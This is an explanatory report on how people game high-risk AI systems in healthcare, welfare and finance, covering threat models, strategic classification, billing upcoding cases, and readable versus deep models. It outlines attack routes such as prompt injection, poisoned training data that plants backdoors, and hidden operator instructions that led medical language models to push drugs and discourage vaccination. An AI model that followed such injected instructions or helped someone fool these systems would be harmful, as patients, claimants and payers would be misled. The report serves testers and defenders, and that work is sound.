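# Deliberate manipulation of high-risk AI systems in healthcare, public services, policing and finance

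## What high-risk AI systems are and what it means to game them

A high-risk AI system is one whose decisions can seriously affect a person's health, safety, rights or access to essential services. Hospitals use them to flag scans for a second look, benefit agencies use them to choose which claims to check before paying, and insurers use them to help decide whether to cover a treatment. The European Union's AI Act sets a legal test for which systems count as high-risk.

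Gaming a system means acting so that it treats a person or case as more eligible, healthier, sicker or safer than it is. This can involve attacking the model, such as by altering an image so that the software misreads it. People can also game a system without attacking the model, because many of these systems rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what the decision-maker wants to know. A billing code, for instance, is a proxy for an illness. Someone who changes the code when the illness has not changed has gamed the system, even though the model processed the record as its developers intended.

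### Three kinds of system

An image classifier turns a picture into a category or a score. Sweden's breast screening programme tested one on about 53,000 women in the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that commercial software scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, every scan had the standard two readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the software, Transpara, as a convolutional neural network, a type of deep network suited to images.

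Jessie Gommers of Radboud University Medical Centre and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026, as HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reported. Their main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) gives 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AusDoc's headline calls that a 12% cut, but the interval allows anything from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. The trial therefore supports the claim it was designed to test, that AI-supported reading is no worse, but does not settle whether it is better. Screening with the software did catch a larger share of the cancers,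 80.5% against 73.8%. A manipulator would care about the cut-off, because a scan that scores 9 when it should score 10 is read by one person instead of two.

A risk-scoring system calculates its scores from records. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one to check requests for advances, which are early payments that new Universal Credit claimants can request while they wait for their first regular benefit payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a classifier that learns from the outcomes of past requests and estimates the probability that each new request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who makes the decision without seeing the score or knowing that the model sent the case. DWP also mixes in a control group of other requests.

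The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) provided 1.4 million Universal Credit advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25. It reports that its model for flagging risky requests is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the department's most senior official put direct savings at a modest sum of under £5 million over three years, from around 7,000 requests that staff rejected. DWP withholds the model's architecture, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is a deep network or something simpler.

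Language models, the third kind, take in text. DWP also has one of these. Its *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes software that reads about 25,000 scanned letters a day and flags people who may need urgent help, for example because of suicidal thoughts or domestic abuse. Staff review what the software flags, and it plays no part in deciding who gets a benefit. A letter it misses waits for ordinary casework.

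Some AI systems act as agents, which carry out a task in several steps. In Utah, the company Doctronic is piloting one that gathers a patient's information and recommends whether to renew a prescription. Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported results from the first five months, covering 191 drugs. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's own reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A doctor still approves every renewal in this first phase, and the company will check 10% of cases in the second.

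Utah went further in October 2026, when the company Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions that its software chooses and no doctor writes. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, those for the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10% once a month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes another pilot, for refills by the company August AI, that also moves from review beforehand to review afterwards.

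### How a deep network comes by its behaviour

A deep network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a mammogram. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer outputs the score.

At the outset the weights are more or less random and the score is worthless. Developers then run the network on an example whose right answer they know, and compute a quantity called the loss, which grows as the score departs from that answer. For each weight they calculate whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and they shift all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. They repeat this over a great many examples. In symbols, with f for the network, w for its weights,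 and n examples x₁ … xₙ with right answers y₁ … yₙ, training looks for the w that makes this average small:

(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)]

No step in the procedure produces a reason. If the average comes down, training has succeeded, whatever regularities in the examples brought it down.

DWP's letter scanner is an example of a system that is hard to inspect. The department considered a rule-based alternative that would have searched letters for set patterns of words, and anyone could have read those rules and seen which letters they would miss. It instead chose BART, a model from Facebook's AI laboratory with 24 layers, about 406 million weights and, according to DWP, no manually assigned rules. The software turns each theme into a statement, along the lines of "this letter is about financial hardship", and computes how probable it is that the letter implies the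 statement. DWP says the tool gives a rationale for each flag, but the rationale is the name of a theme. Staff learn what kind of trouble the letter may concern, but not which features of the letter produced the result.

An inspector with white-box access, meaning access to a deep network's weights and internal workings, can follow every multiplication. People still call these networks poorly understood because there is no shorter account, in terms a person can use, that predicts what a network will do with a new letter or scan. Interpretability research has so far provided only part of such an account.

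### Average performance and the worst case

The accuracy figure that comes with a model is nearly always an average. Developers set some examples aside, run the trained model on them and count the errors. A hospital can expect a similar error rate if its future patients resemble those examples and nobody interferes.

A manipulator searches for inputs on which the system fails. Suppose a model errs in the applicant's favour on one in every thousand possible versions of a document. An honest applicant submits one version and will almost never trigger the error. Someone who can try a thousand versions at random has about a 63% chance of triggering it at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Someone who sees the score after each attempt can tell which changes help, and so can do much better than random.

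A system's average error is the probability that it gives a wrong output on a case drawn at random from ordinary use. By the worst-case standard, the system fails on a case x if it gives the wrong output for at least one member of S(x), the set of all altered versions of x that a manipulator could really present. A system can have an average error close to zero and still fail in the worst case on nearly every x, because the inputs it gets wrong may hardly ever turn up in ordinary use and yet lie a small change away from each ordinary case.

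The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, an early policy study of the problem, argues that attackers have an inherent advantage because training data are finite and the variations an attacker can devise are endless. In its main example, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign make a self-driving car's software mistake the sign for a green light. The study is right about the source of the weakness, but its argument doesn't show that every attacker has this advantage, because a manipulator can use only the variations inside S(x). Someone who must post a real letter, gets one attempt and never learns the score has a much harder task than someone who can practise on a private copy of the model.

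Organisations set many of these limits themselves, often for other reasons. For example, DWP allows claimants to apply again after it declines an advance, which is a fair protection for honest people but also gives dishonest ones another try.

The same distinction matters when interpreting test results. The women in the Swedish trial had no reason to tamper with their mammograms, so the trial is good evidence about ordinary screening but not about altered images. DWP's threefold figure is harder to classify because some people who ask for advances are trying to deceive the department. However, the figure is based on human reviewers' decisions, so a fraud that gets past the reviewers does not count against the model.

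Utah's regulator assessed safety in typical use separately from resistance to deliberate attack. In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents and judged that the safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". It also disclosed that an outside red team, which tests systems by attacking them, had found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. The office cited hard stops against unauthorised dispensing of controlled drugs as a further safeguard. These can work even when someone has manipulated the model, provided that they sit outside it.

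### Where a manipulator can act

There are five main points of attack.

- The input: someone alters the scan, photograph or record that the model will assess, so that the output comes out wrong.
- The instruction: someone puts text where a language model will read it, so that the model follows the text as a command, which is known as prompt injection.
- The training data: someone plants false or crafted examples among those from which the model learns, which can leave behind a backdoor, a fault that shows only when a particular trigger is present.
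- The supplied model: someone tampers with a ready-made model before it reaches the organisation that will use it.
- The human reviewer: someone misleads, overloads or wins over the person whose job is to catch the model's mistakes.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry Cybersecurity* (2023) adds model copying and the exploitation of ordinary software flaws. Copying matters here mainly because a manipulator can practice on the copy in private.

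How much each point matters depends on what the system can do. DWP's letter scanner reads whatever the public writes, uses a model from one outside company, and was developed mostly by staff of another, Accenture. But it produces only theme labels for the letters and reports based on them, chiefly a daily list of people who may be vulnerable. A misleading letter might get the wrong label or a wrong place on that list, but a hidden command could not make the scanner send a payment. An attacker could gain more by manipulating an agent that can issue a prescription.

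Training data can also become unreliable without anyone attacking it. DWP retrains its advances model on the recorded outcomes of past requests when performance drops significantly. An undetected fraud would presumably be recorded as an honest request, so successful gaming could make the next version more likely to let similar requests through.

### How widely organisations use these systems

The firmest figures are for hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of non-federal US acute-care hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Its definition of predictive AI includes older statistical methods, so this is not a count of deep networks. Among the users, 80% had models from the company that supplied their records system, so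 a weakness in one vendor's model could appear in many hospitals at once. The fastest-growing use was billing, which rose from 36% of users to 61%. Most users had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy (82%) and for bias (74%), and 79% evaluated or monitored models after introducing them. The paper does not report any checks for resistance to manipulation.

Generative AI, which writes text, came later. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals used it within their records systems and another 24.7% planned to adopt it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. By early 2026, over 80% of the 1,692 doctors who answered the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* used AI in their work, though mostly for documentation and summaries, much of which would not be high-risk. In a Czech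 survey, 67.6% of health facilities were using or testing AI, most often in radiology, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny nemocnic využívají umělou inteligenci, Vojtěch chystá novou strategii*.

There is no comparable percentage for insurers, but there are examples of schemes that use AI. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began a six-year programme in six states in January 2026. According to the ACR, the radiologists' professional body, technology companies in the programme use AI together with clinicians to handle prior authorisation, the approval that some treatments need in advance. According to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, private plans within Medicare already used AI for this purpose, and the public programme may be repealed.

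The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counted one machine learning model in use at DWP and four in development or testing. The count evidently covers only work on fraud and error, since it omits the letter scanner, which is also a machine learning model. None of these figures measures use by tax agencies, police forces or banks, which can't be inferred from the hospital percentages.

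Surveys of this sort also depend on organisations knowing which AI systems they use. *Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University wrote for the UK government, drew on interviews with five client firms in insurance, banking and media. Some did not know that their operations used AI. The others recognised the security risks but had nobody in-house with the expertise to assess them.

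## Working out who could gain from a wrong decision

A threat model is a written account of who might manipulate a system and how. For each possible manipulator, it records what they would gain, what they could change, what the change would require of them and what they know about the system. A tester needs it to specify S(x), the altered cases a manipulator could present, because these differ between a patient and a hospital.

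The analysis starts with the decision, before anyone looks at the model. An approval system can wrongly approve or wrongly refuse, and somebody may gain from either mistake. Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, suggests asking whether the people who send data to a system want the same result as the people who run it. They often do, as when a woman having a mammogram and her hospital both want the software to read it correctly. But if an insurer used the same software to decide whether to pay for surgery, the surgeon's employer would gain from a high score and the insurer from a low one. The threat model therefore has to be redone for each use, even when the software hasn't changed.

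| Who | What they could gain | What they can change | What it costs them | What they know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Treatment, a certificate, cheaper insurance | What they tell a doctor or a chatbot | Little money, but a risk of the wrong treatment | Usually just the final decision |
| Care providers | Higher payments, approval for treatment they think necessary | Codes, notes, the choice of which images to send | Staff time, audits, penalties | The results of thousands of past claims |
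| Claimants and borrowers | A payment or a loan | Answers and documents | Prosecution, loss of the benefit | The results of their own few attempts |
| Organised fraud groups | The same payments, many times over | Whole applications, including forged identities | Setting up the method, then little per attempt | Pooled results from all attempts |
| Insiders and suppliers | Sales, bribes, bonuses | The model, its instructions, its training data | Their job, prosecution | Possibly everything |
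| Hostile states | Disruption, public distrust | Whatever they can break into or supply | Exposure and retaliation | Whatever they can steal or work out |

Patients can want errors in either direction. The same person gains by looking sicker when seeking treatment and healthier when applying for life insurance. A tester who only tries to push scores up will miss manipulation that pushes them down.

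Care providers are usually better placed than patients to manipulate an insurer's system, because a hospital can learn how the system behaves from which claims the insurer pays, without ever seeing the model. Their motives are also mixed. Finlayson points to research suggesting that many physicians think they have to manipulate claims to provide good care. These physicians would not think of themselves as attackers, and a threat model that lists only criminals will leave them out.

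Fraud groups can reuse a method across hundreds of applications, so they may find one worth developing even if it wouldn't be worth a single claimant's time.

Insiders and suppliers can change the system itself. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes a common arrangement in which an outside company adds instructions, which the user never sees, to each question before passing it to a language model. The researchers tried to use such instructions to increase prescriptions of one drug, recommend long lists of unnecessary scans, and discourage COVID-19 vaccination. The drug's manufacturer would profit from the extra prescriptions, and a scanning clinic from the extra scans. Discouraging vaccination brings in no money, but it might suit a hostile state.

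States are hard to fit into a calculation of profit. Making manipulation more expensive deters a fraudster, but a government that wants to disrupt a hospital may be willing to spend the money. However, it also has plenty of other ways to do harm. Finlayson notes that people have known how to hack pacemakers for over a decade and that few seem to want to. He also told Axios (*A blind spot for medical AI*, 2019) that a murderer would have more effective methods than tampering with a diagnosis.

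The organisation that runs the system could also gain from a wrong decision. An insurer, for example, saves money whenever its software wrongly refuses a treatment. Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) that we shouldn't assume decision-makers act in society's interest, and that some use the threat of gaming as an excuse for hiding poor design.

### Four conditions for gaming

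An incentive is not enough to make gaming possible. Cofone and Strandburg, who are law professors, set out four conditions that must all hold before disclosing something about a system seriously increases the risk of gaming. They were writing about disclosure, but the conditions also work as a general screen:

1. The system relies on a loose proxy, so that there is a gap between what it measures and what the decision-maker wants to know.
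2. The person can change the features that the system measures.
3. The change is worth what it costs.
4. The change improves the person's result without improving their true eligibility.

*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) shows the gaps between what a decision-maker wants to know and what a system uses, through an imaginary system that helps a parole board decide whom to release. The board wants to know whether a prisoner will commit a violent crime, but the system predicts rearrest because the available data record arrests. It bases the prediction on features such as previous jobs and behaviour in prison, taken from records that may be wrong. A prisoner can't influence the choice of rearrest as the target. They can only change their features by behaving differently, or falsify the records.

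Cofone and Strandburg expect falsified records to be a minor problem, because decision-makers can take data from third parties or check it. That is reasonable for a bank that gets payment histories from a credit bureau, but much less so for medical billing, where the organisation that receives the money also writes the record. They also argue that complex models are harder to game, since a person would have to coordinate changes to many features without knowing how the model combines them. This argument is more convincing for an individual than for a hospital group with software and years of past claims to learn from.

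The Department for Work and Pensions' model for flagging risky requests for Universal Credit advances meets two of the conditions fairly clearly. It is a loose proxy, because it was trained on past outcomes that depended on what human reviewers noticed. An applicant who changes an answer to look less risky also does not become more entitled to the money. Whether applicants can change the features that affect the model's output depends on which details it uses and how many of them the department checks against other records.

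Whether gaming the model is worthwhile depends on who is applying. The average advance in 2024–25 was about £570. Since this is an early payment, a genuine claimant who stays on the benefit gains little beyond getting the money sooner. Someone who plans to disappear, or who applies under many names, keeps the whole sum each time. Neither kind of applicant learns their score, and because the department also reviews a control group, they can't tell from a manual review that the model flagged them. A threat model for this system should therefore rank organised fraud well above gaming by ordinary claimants.

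In Cofone and Strandburg's example, a would-be borrower learns what raises the credit score a bank uses for lending, and so pays debts on time and keeps borrowing low relative to salary. The borrower can change these features, and the loan may well be worth the effort, but this isn't gaming because the changes make the borrower more likely to repay. Cofone and Strandburg add that Canadian banks disclose the measures they use for mortgages, such as income, employment and liquid assets, and that they see no gaming of these.

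The answer changes if an employer uses the same score to choose staff. Cofone and Strandburg note that there is little evidence that credit status predicts productivity. A candidate who clears a debt to raise the score is no better at the job, so all four conditions can hold. They can also hold in lending if the bank accepts the applicant's own statement of income, because a false figure is easy to write and doesn't help the applicant repay.

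### When gaming pays

The requirement that a change be worth its cost has a mathematical form, which computer scientists call strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule f, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Contestant has true features x and can present altered features y instead, at a cost c(x, y). Contestant chooses the y that makes this quantity largest:

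f(y) − c(x, y)

A rejected Contestant gains 2 by moving from −1 to 1, so it changes its features only if some acceptable set of features y costs less than 2, and then it picks the cheapest one. Jury succeeds when its decision on the altered features matches the right answer for the original ones. When real money is involved, the value of a favourable decision replaces the 2. The paper's example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, which does predict success at school, but parents who find out can fill an attic with unread books.

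Suppose an insurer pays $900 extra for any claim that scores at least 10 points for severity, and each false diagnosis code adds 2 points. If a patient's true score is 7, the provider needs two false codes to get the extra $900, because one raises the score only to 9 and the second raises it to 11.

| Points required | Cost of each false code | Codes needed | Total cost | Profit from gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
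| 10 | $150 | 2 | $300 | $600 |
| 10 | $500 | 2 | $1,000 | −$100 |
| 14 | $150 | 4 | $600 | $300 |

Gaming is profitable when it costs $150 a code. Better audits that raise the cost to $500 make it unprofitable. Raising the requirement to 14 points does not, and the insurer would also refuse an honest provider whose patient truly scores 12. To stop the gaming provider by raising the requirement, the insurer would have to set it at 18 points and refuse every honest claim from 10 to 17.

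Most of the expected cost of submitting a false code comes from the risk of getting caught. Suppose a false code takes $50 of staff time, and auditors have a 2% chance of finding it and charge a $5,000 penalty when they do. The expected cost is $50 + 0.02 × $5,000 = $150. If auditors raise their chance of finding it to 9%, the expected cost rises to $500. Software that finds and writes up plausible codes can remove most of the $50, but the expected penalty depends on the auditors.

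Some gaming is profitable even at $500 a code. A patient who truly scores 8 or 9 needs only one false code, which leaves a profit of $400. Hardt and colleagues would choose a rule that anticipates the gaming. Since each provider can afford one false code, the insurer could require 12 points. Patients who truly score 10 or 11 would reach 12 with one false code, and patients at 8 or 9 would not. Every decision would then be correct by Jury's measure, but only because deserving providers had submitted a false code, and any who refused would lose the money. This seems a good reason to spend on audits and better evidence before raising the requirement.

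Calculating the best rule can also be difficult. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for separable costs, where c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. Each starting point x and each end point y has its own value, and the cost is the difference between them, as with the price of extra books. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known efficient method always works.

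A model that ignores gaming can end up little better than guessing. In a simulation in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), such a model classified 81% of cases correctly when people left their features alone, but only about 54% when they changed them strategically. Guessing would have achieved 50%. A model trained to anticipate these changes classified about 80% correctly despite them, but its training relied on knowing how much effort or money people needed to change their features, which a real insurer or agency can only estimate.

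Those costs also change over time. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that made admission tests optional during the pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. In the paper's model, a decision rule can affect the later cost of gaming by an uncertain amount. In the experiments, a decision-maker who planned for this gave up some accuracy at first but lost less overall. Something similar may happen in medicine, where payment rules have created a market for software that helps hospitals find more codes.

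### Upcoding and AI in medical billing

Upcoding means billing for a more serious illness or a more expensive service than the facts support. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, used it to show that people in health care already had reasons to tailor data to a machine. Finlayson calls it a precursor of adversarial attacks and arguably a dull example of one. Insurers were using machine learning for a first pass at approving or refusing claims. Several codes could often describe the same procedure, and clinicians didn't know which would lead to a refusal, so billing staff tried combinations and kept those that worked. Finlayson puts hospitals' spending on billing at up to $99,000 per physician per year. The researchers knew of no cutting-edge attacks in health care then, according to Cosmos' *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable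 to attack*.

The largest recent cases concern Medicare Advantage, in which private plans insure older Americans at public expense. Mondaq's *Recent DOJ Settlements Highlight False Claims Act Scrutiny Of Medicare Advantage Providers* explains that the government pays each plan a monthly sum for every member, and pays more for members whose diagnosis codes indicate worse health. Some plans pass on a fixed percentage of this money to the doctors' groups that treat their members, so an extra code can benefit both the plan and the doctors. An insurer can therefore gain from gaming its bills to the government, although it may also be the target of gaming by the hospitals it pays.

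In January 2026, five affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, a large insurer and care provider, agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations about codes from 2009 to 2018. Mondaq's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Settle Medicare Risk Adjustment Fraud Case For $556 Million* reports the Justice Department's allegation that Kaiser searched its data for diagnoses it had not yet submitted, then asked doctors to add them to patients' records, sometimes more than a year after the visit. Kaiser also allegedly set targets for these additions and tied bonuses to them. The government estimated that Kaiser gained about $1 billion this way. If that is right, the settlement was little more than half of the gain, which would be a weak deterrent by the reasoning in the billing example.

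The Villages Health System, a group of doctors in Florida, agreed to pay $541.5 million over codes from 2020 to 2024. According to National Law Review's *The Villages Health System $541.5 Million Settlement*, the group reported itself and filed for bankruptcy partly because it could not repay the plans. The insurer Aetna settled for $117.7 million in March 2026. The Department of Justice's *AIDS Healthcare Foundation Agrees to Pay $1.44M to Settle False Claims Act* (2026) describes a much smaller organization, a charity that allegedly submitted false or invalid codes or failed to delete them.

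These cases show people gaming a payment formula through its proxies, and most of the allegations don't involve AI. *Avoiding False Claims Act Landmines in AI-Assisted Coding and Medical Billing* (Ruttinger, 2025) discusses the clearest example of software producing the wrong codes, a $23 million settlement by University of Colorado Health. ICD10monitor's *Avoiding AI-Driven Upcoding* reports that the government alleged an automated system had assigned improper codes to emergency visits. A software rule that favours the higher code affects every visit that fits it, rather than one bill at a time as a person would.

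Newer tools include AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, and coding tools, which read the notes and suggest codes. National Law Review's *AI in Medical Documentation and Coding* cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for these purposes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. It also reports that the US Government Accountability Office found few independent studies of the tools' accuracy.

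The evidence about money is better. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, studied 1,565 of its physicians, 698 of whom used AI scribes, over about 1.2 million visits. TechTarget's *Study: AI scribes boost physician productivity, increase revenue* reports that physicians who used the scribes billed 5.8% more value units, the measure by which Medicare sets physicians' pay, and saw 2.8% more patients. So roughly half of the increase came from billing more per visit. The researchers valued the whole increase at $3,044 per physician per year. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) covers a Peterson Health Technology Institute report in which another health system gained $1,004 per provider per month, almost four times as much over a year.

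The San Francisco researchers found no increase in refused claims, which TechTarget takes to mean that the notes met insurers' standards. But the lack of extra refusals is weak evidence against upcoding, because insurers pay upcoded claims when they don't detect the upcoding. The researchers left open whether the extra billing reflected more care, more accurate codes or inflated ones. The physicians who used the scribes had also chosen to do so, and may have differed from those who didn't in ways that affected billing.

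Insurers have tried to work out who gains by comparing hospitals' billing codes with the treatment patients received. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers, estimated that more intensive hospital coding cost its companies $942 million between 2023 and 2025. Digital Trends' *There's another reason to scoff at AI* reports that $653 million of this came from about 55,000 extra cases classed as complex, at about $11,800 each. Hospitals where coding grew fastest classed more bowel operations as complex, yet their patients' use of intensive care, transfusions and repeat operations was similar or lower. The association found the same pattern in maternity care. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* describes a sharp rise in codes for serious anaemia after bleeding, although many of the women never received a transfusion or other appropriate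 treatment.

The American Hospital Association replies that patients are older and sicker and that AI makes records more accurate. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that the companies that sell the tools blame the billing system. Both replies have some force. Adding a code for anaemia is a correction if the patient had it and the old notes left it out. The treatment comparisons are the best evidence that some of the new codes are inflated, but they come from the organisations that pay the bills, and they can't separate the effect of AI from that of more eager human coders. A more convincing study would assign the tools to doctors at random and have independent reviewers compare each code with a recording of the visit.

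National Law Review's *False Claims Act Roundup Series- Q1 2026* (2026) reports that the health department's inspector general now lists the use of AI among the risks in Medicare Advantage coding. From 2027, Medicare will also disregard diagnoses that are not linked to a face-to-face visit when it calculates payments, so a company will no longer be able to profit from a diagnosis that it found only by searching old records.

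### Whether real attackers use optimised methods

The schemes alleged in these settlements did not require a mathematical attack on a model. Much of the research on adversarial examples studies gradient-based attacks, which reuse the calculation that trains a network. The attacker works out whether a small increase in each input number would raise or lower the score, then changes the numbers accordingly. This normally requires white-box access to the model or a close copy.

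Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with people in industry, argued that real attackers don't compute gradients. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify one who had. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for software that looks for break-ins on computer networks, where outsiders can't see the model or test inputs on it, and the practical attacks are simple changes made without feedback from the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" attacks on machine learning and found that academics had carried out some without malice, while others would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted. In 2019, Matthew Lungren, a radiology AI researcher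 at Stanford, made a similar objection to Finlayson's work, telling Axios that there were many easier ways to defraud the system.

The billing cases support the objection about gradients, but they don't show that attackers avoid optimisation. An attacker can change an input at random, keep whatever improves the result and repeat. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that someone trying to get malicious software past a detector could work this way. Billing staff who try combinations of codes are doing the same thing slowly. A tool that searches every record for codes that raise payment does it faster, even if its users only want complete records.

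Finlayson also expected people to prefer methods they could defend. He thought few doctors would send an insurer a faked scan, but many would be comfortable choosing the most favourable of several genuine ones. In 2019 he considered attacks on medical images unrealistic for the time being, because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image software to approve claims. That reason concerns incentives, so a tester should check whether it still holds for the system being tested.

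The enforcement record is biased toward schemes that involve many employees and leave written targets, because insiders can expose them. The Kaiser case began with whistleblowers, the Aetna case came partly from a former coding auditor, and the Villages group reported itself. One person with a copy of a model and a slightly altered file might leave no witness, and the insurer might record the result as an ordinary claim. The absence of known cases is therefore better evidence that such attacks are uncommon than that they never happen.

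For most systems, testers should begin with the methods people already use, which are false entries, late additions to records, selective evidence and repeated attempts. They should then test automated trial and error wherever a manipulator can submit many cases and see the results. Gradient-based tests matter most when someone in the threat model could obtain the model itself, for example because the supplier sells it to both hospitals and the insurers that check their claims.

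## Choosing between a model people can read and a deep network

An organisation that knows who would gain from its mistakes still has to choose a model. For many decisions it could use a readable model, meaning one whose whole rule a person can follow from input to output. A rule list is a short series of if-then statements. A points score adds or subtracts a few points for each fact about a case, as many medical risk scores do. An additive model extends this idea by giving each feature its own curve:

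score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The curve f₁ might show how many points each age from 18 to 90 contributes, and anyone who can read a graph can check whether it makes sense. The explainable boosting machine, a modern version of this kind of model, learns its curves from data and also includes terms for some pairs of features.

### The case for each

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that organisations should use readable models for such decisions instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. Her main example is COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but a learning algorithm called CORELS produced three rules that did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict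 an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

CORELS finds its rules by making this quantity as small as possible:

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by cutting the error by at least one percentage point.

Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models are always harder to read, at least for records whose fields mean something to people. In her work predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading the models and correcting the problems they found in the data. The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence against deep networks than it may seem, because COMPAS was not built with machine learning. Rudin thinks people could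 read it if its owner published it.

She also objects to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, people could use the explanation instead of the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share this low opinion of explanations for individual patients but draw a different conclusion. They want rigorous validation on an institution's own data and data from elsewhere, and they caution against requiring explainability. The philosopher Alex John London holds a similar view. According to *“Just” accuracy?* by Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), he points out that doctors have prescribed aspirin and lithium without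 knowing how they work. He thinks doctors can do without an explanation if tests show that a system is accurate, and that insisting on one may leave patients with a less accurate system.

Rueda and colleagues accept this for outcomes but not for rationing. They argue that when a hospital decides who gets a donated liver, fairness requires that people can find out how the system reached its decision. Babic and colleagues, whom HealthExec quotes, would give up some accuracy in such cases to make the procedure fair, although they think enthusiasm for explainable AI in health care is generally overstated.

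### What changes when someone is trying to cheat

Both sides argue mostly about honest error. London's comparison with drugs gets weaker when someone can gain by fooling the system. Lithium's effect on a patient doesn't depend on who profits from it, but a hospital's billing staff can change what they submit once they learn what gets a favorable result from an insurer's model. Validation on past claims can't measure how the model will perform after that change. Ghassemi and colleagues' position is compatible with testing against deliberate attacks, but such validation would have to go well beyond checking accuracy at another hospital.

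Rudin's position has a different difficulty, since a manipulator can also read a rule that its owner can read. She replies that people can game a system because its designers built it badly, and that raising a credit score should mean becoming a better borrower. Her reply doesn't address lies, such as a false statement of income.

The advantage of a readable model is that its owner can calculate how much a lie is worth. In an additive model without pair terms, the most that a manipulator can take off a score is

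the sum, over every field i that they can falsify, of fᵢ(xᵢ) − (the lowest value of fᵢ)

Suppose a benefits agency investigates any claim that scores 10 or more for fraud risk. The claimant's statement about savings adds 0 to 4 points, and their statement about length of residence adds 0 to 2. Everything else comes from tax and payroll records. Lies can remove at most 6 points, so the agency will still investigate every claim with a true score of 16 or more, but claims with true scores between 10 and 15 might escape. The agency can see that checking savings against bank records would close most of this gap.

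A deep network doesn't allow such a simple sum, because the effect of changing one field can depend on all the others. With 30 yes-or-no fields, there are over a billion combinations. This complexity makes weak points harder for an outsider to find, as Cofone and Strandburg argued, but it also makes them harder for the owner to find and fix.

An organisation can use a readable model without publishing it, but secrecy protects a short rule less well than a deep network because there is less to work out. A hospital group with thousands of past claims could probably use ordinary statistics to estimate how many points a simple score gives each factor.

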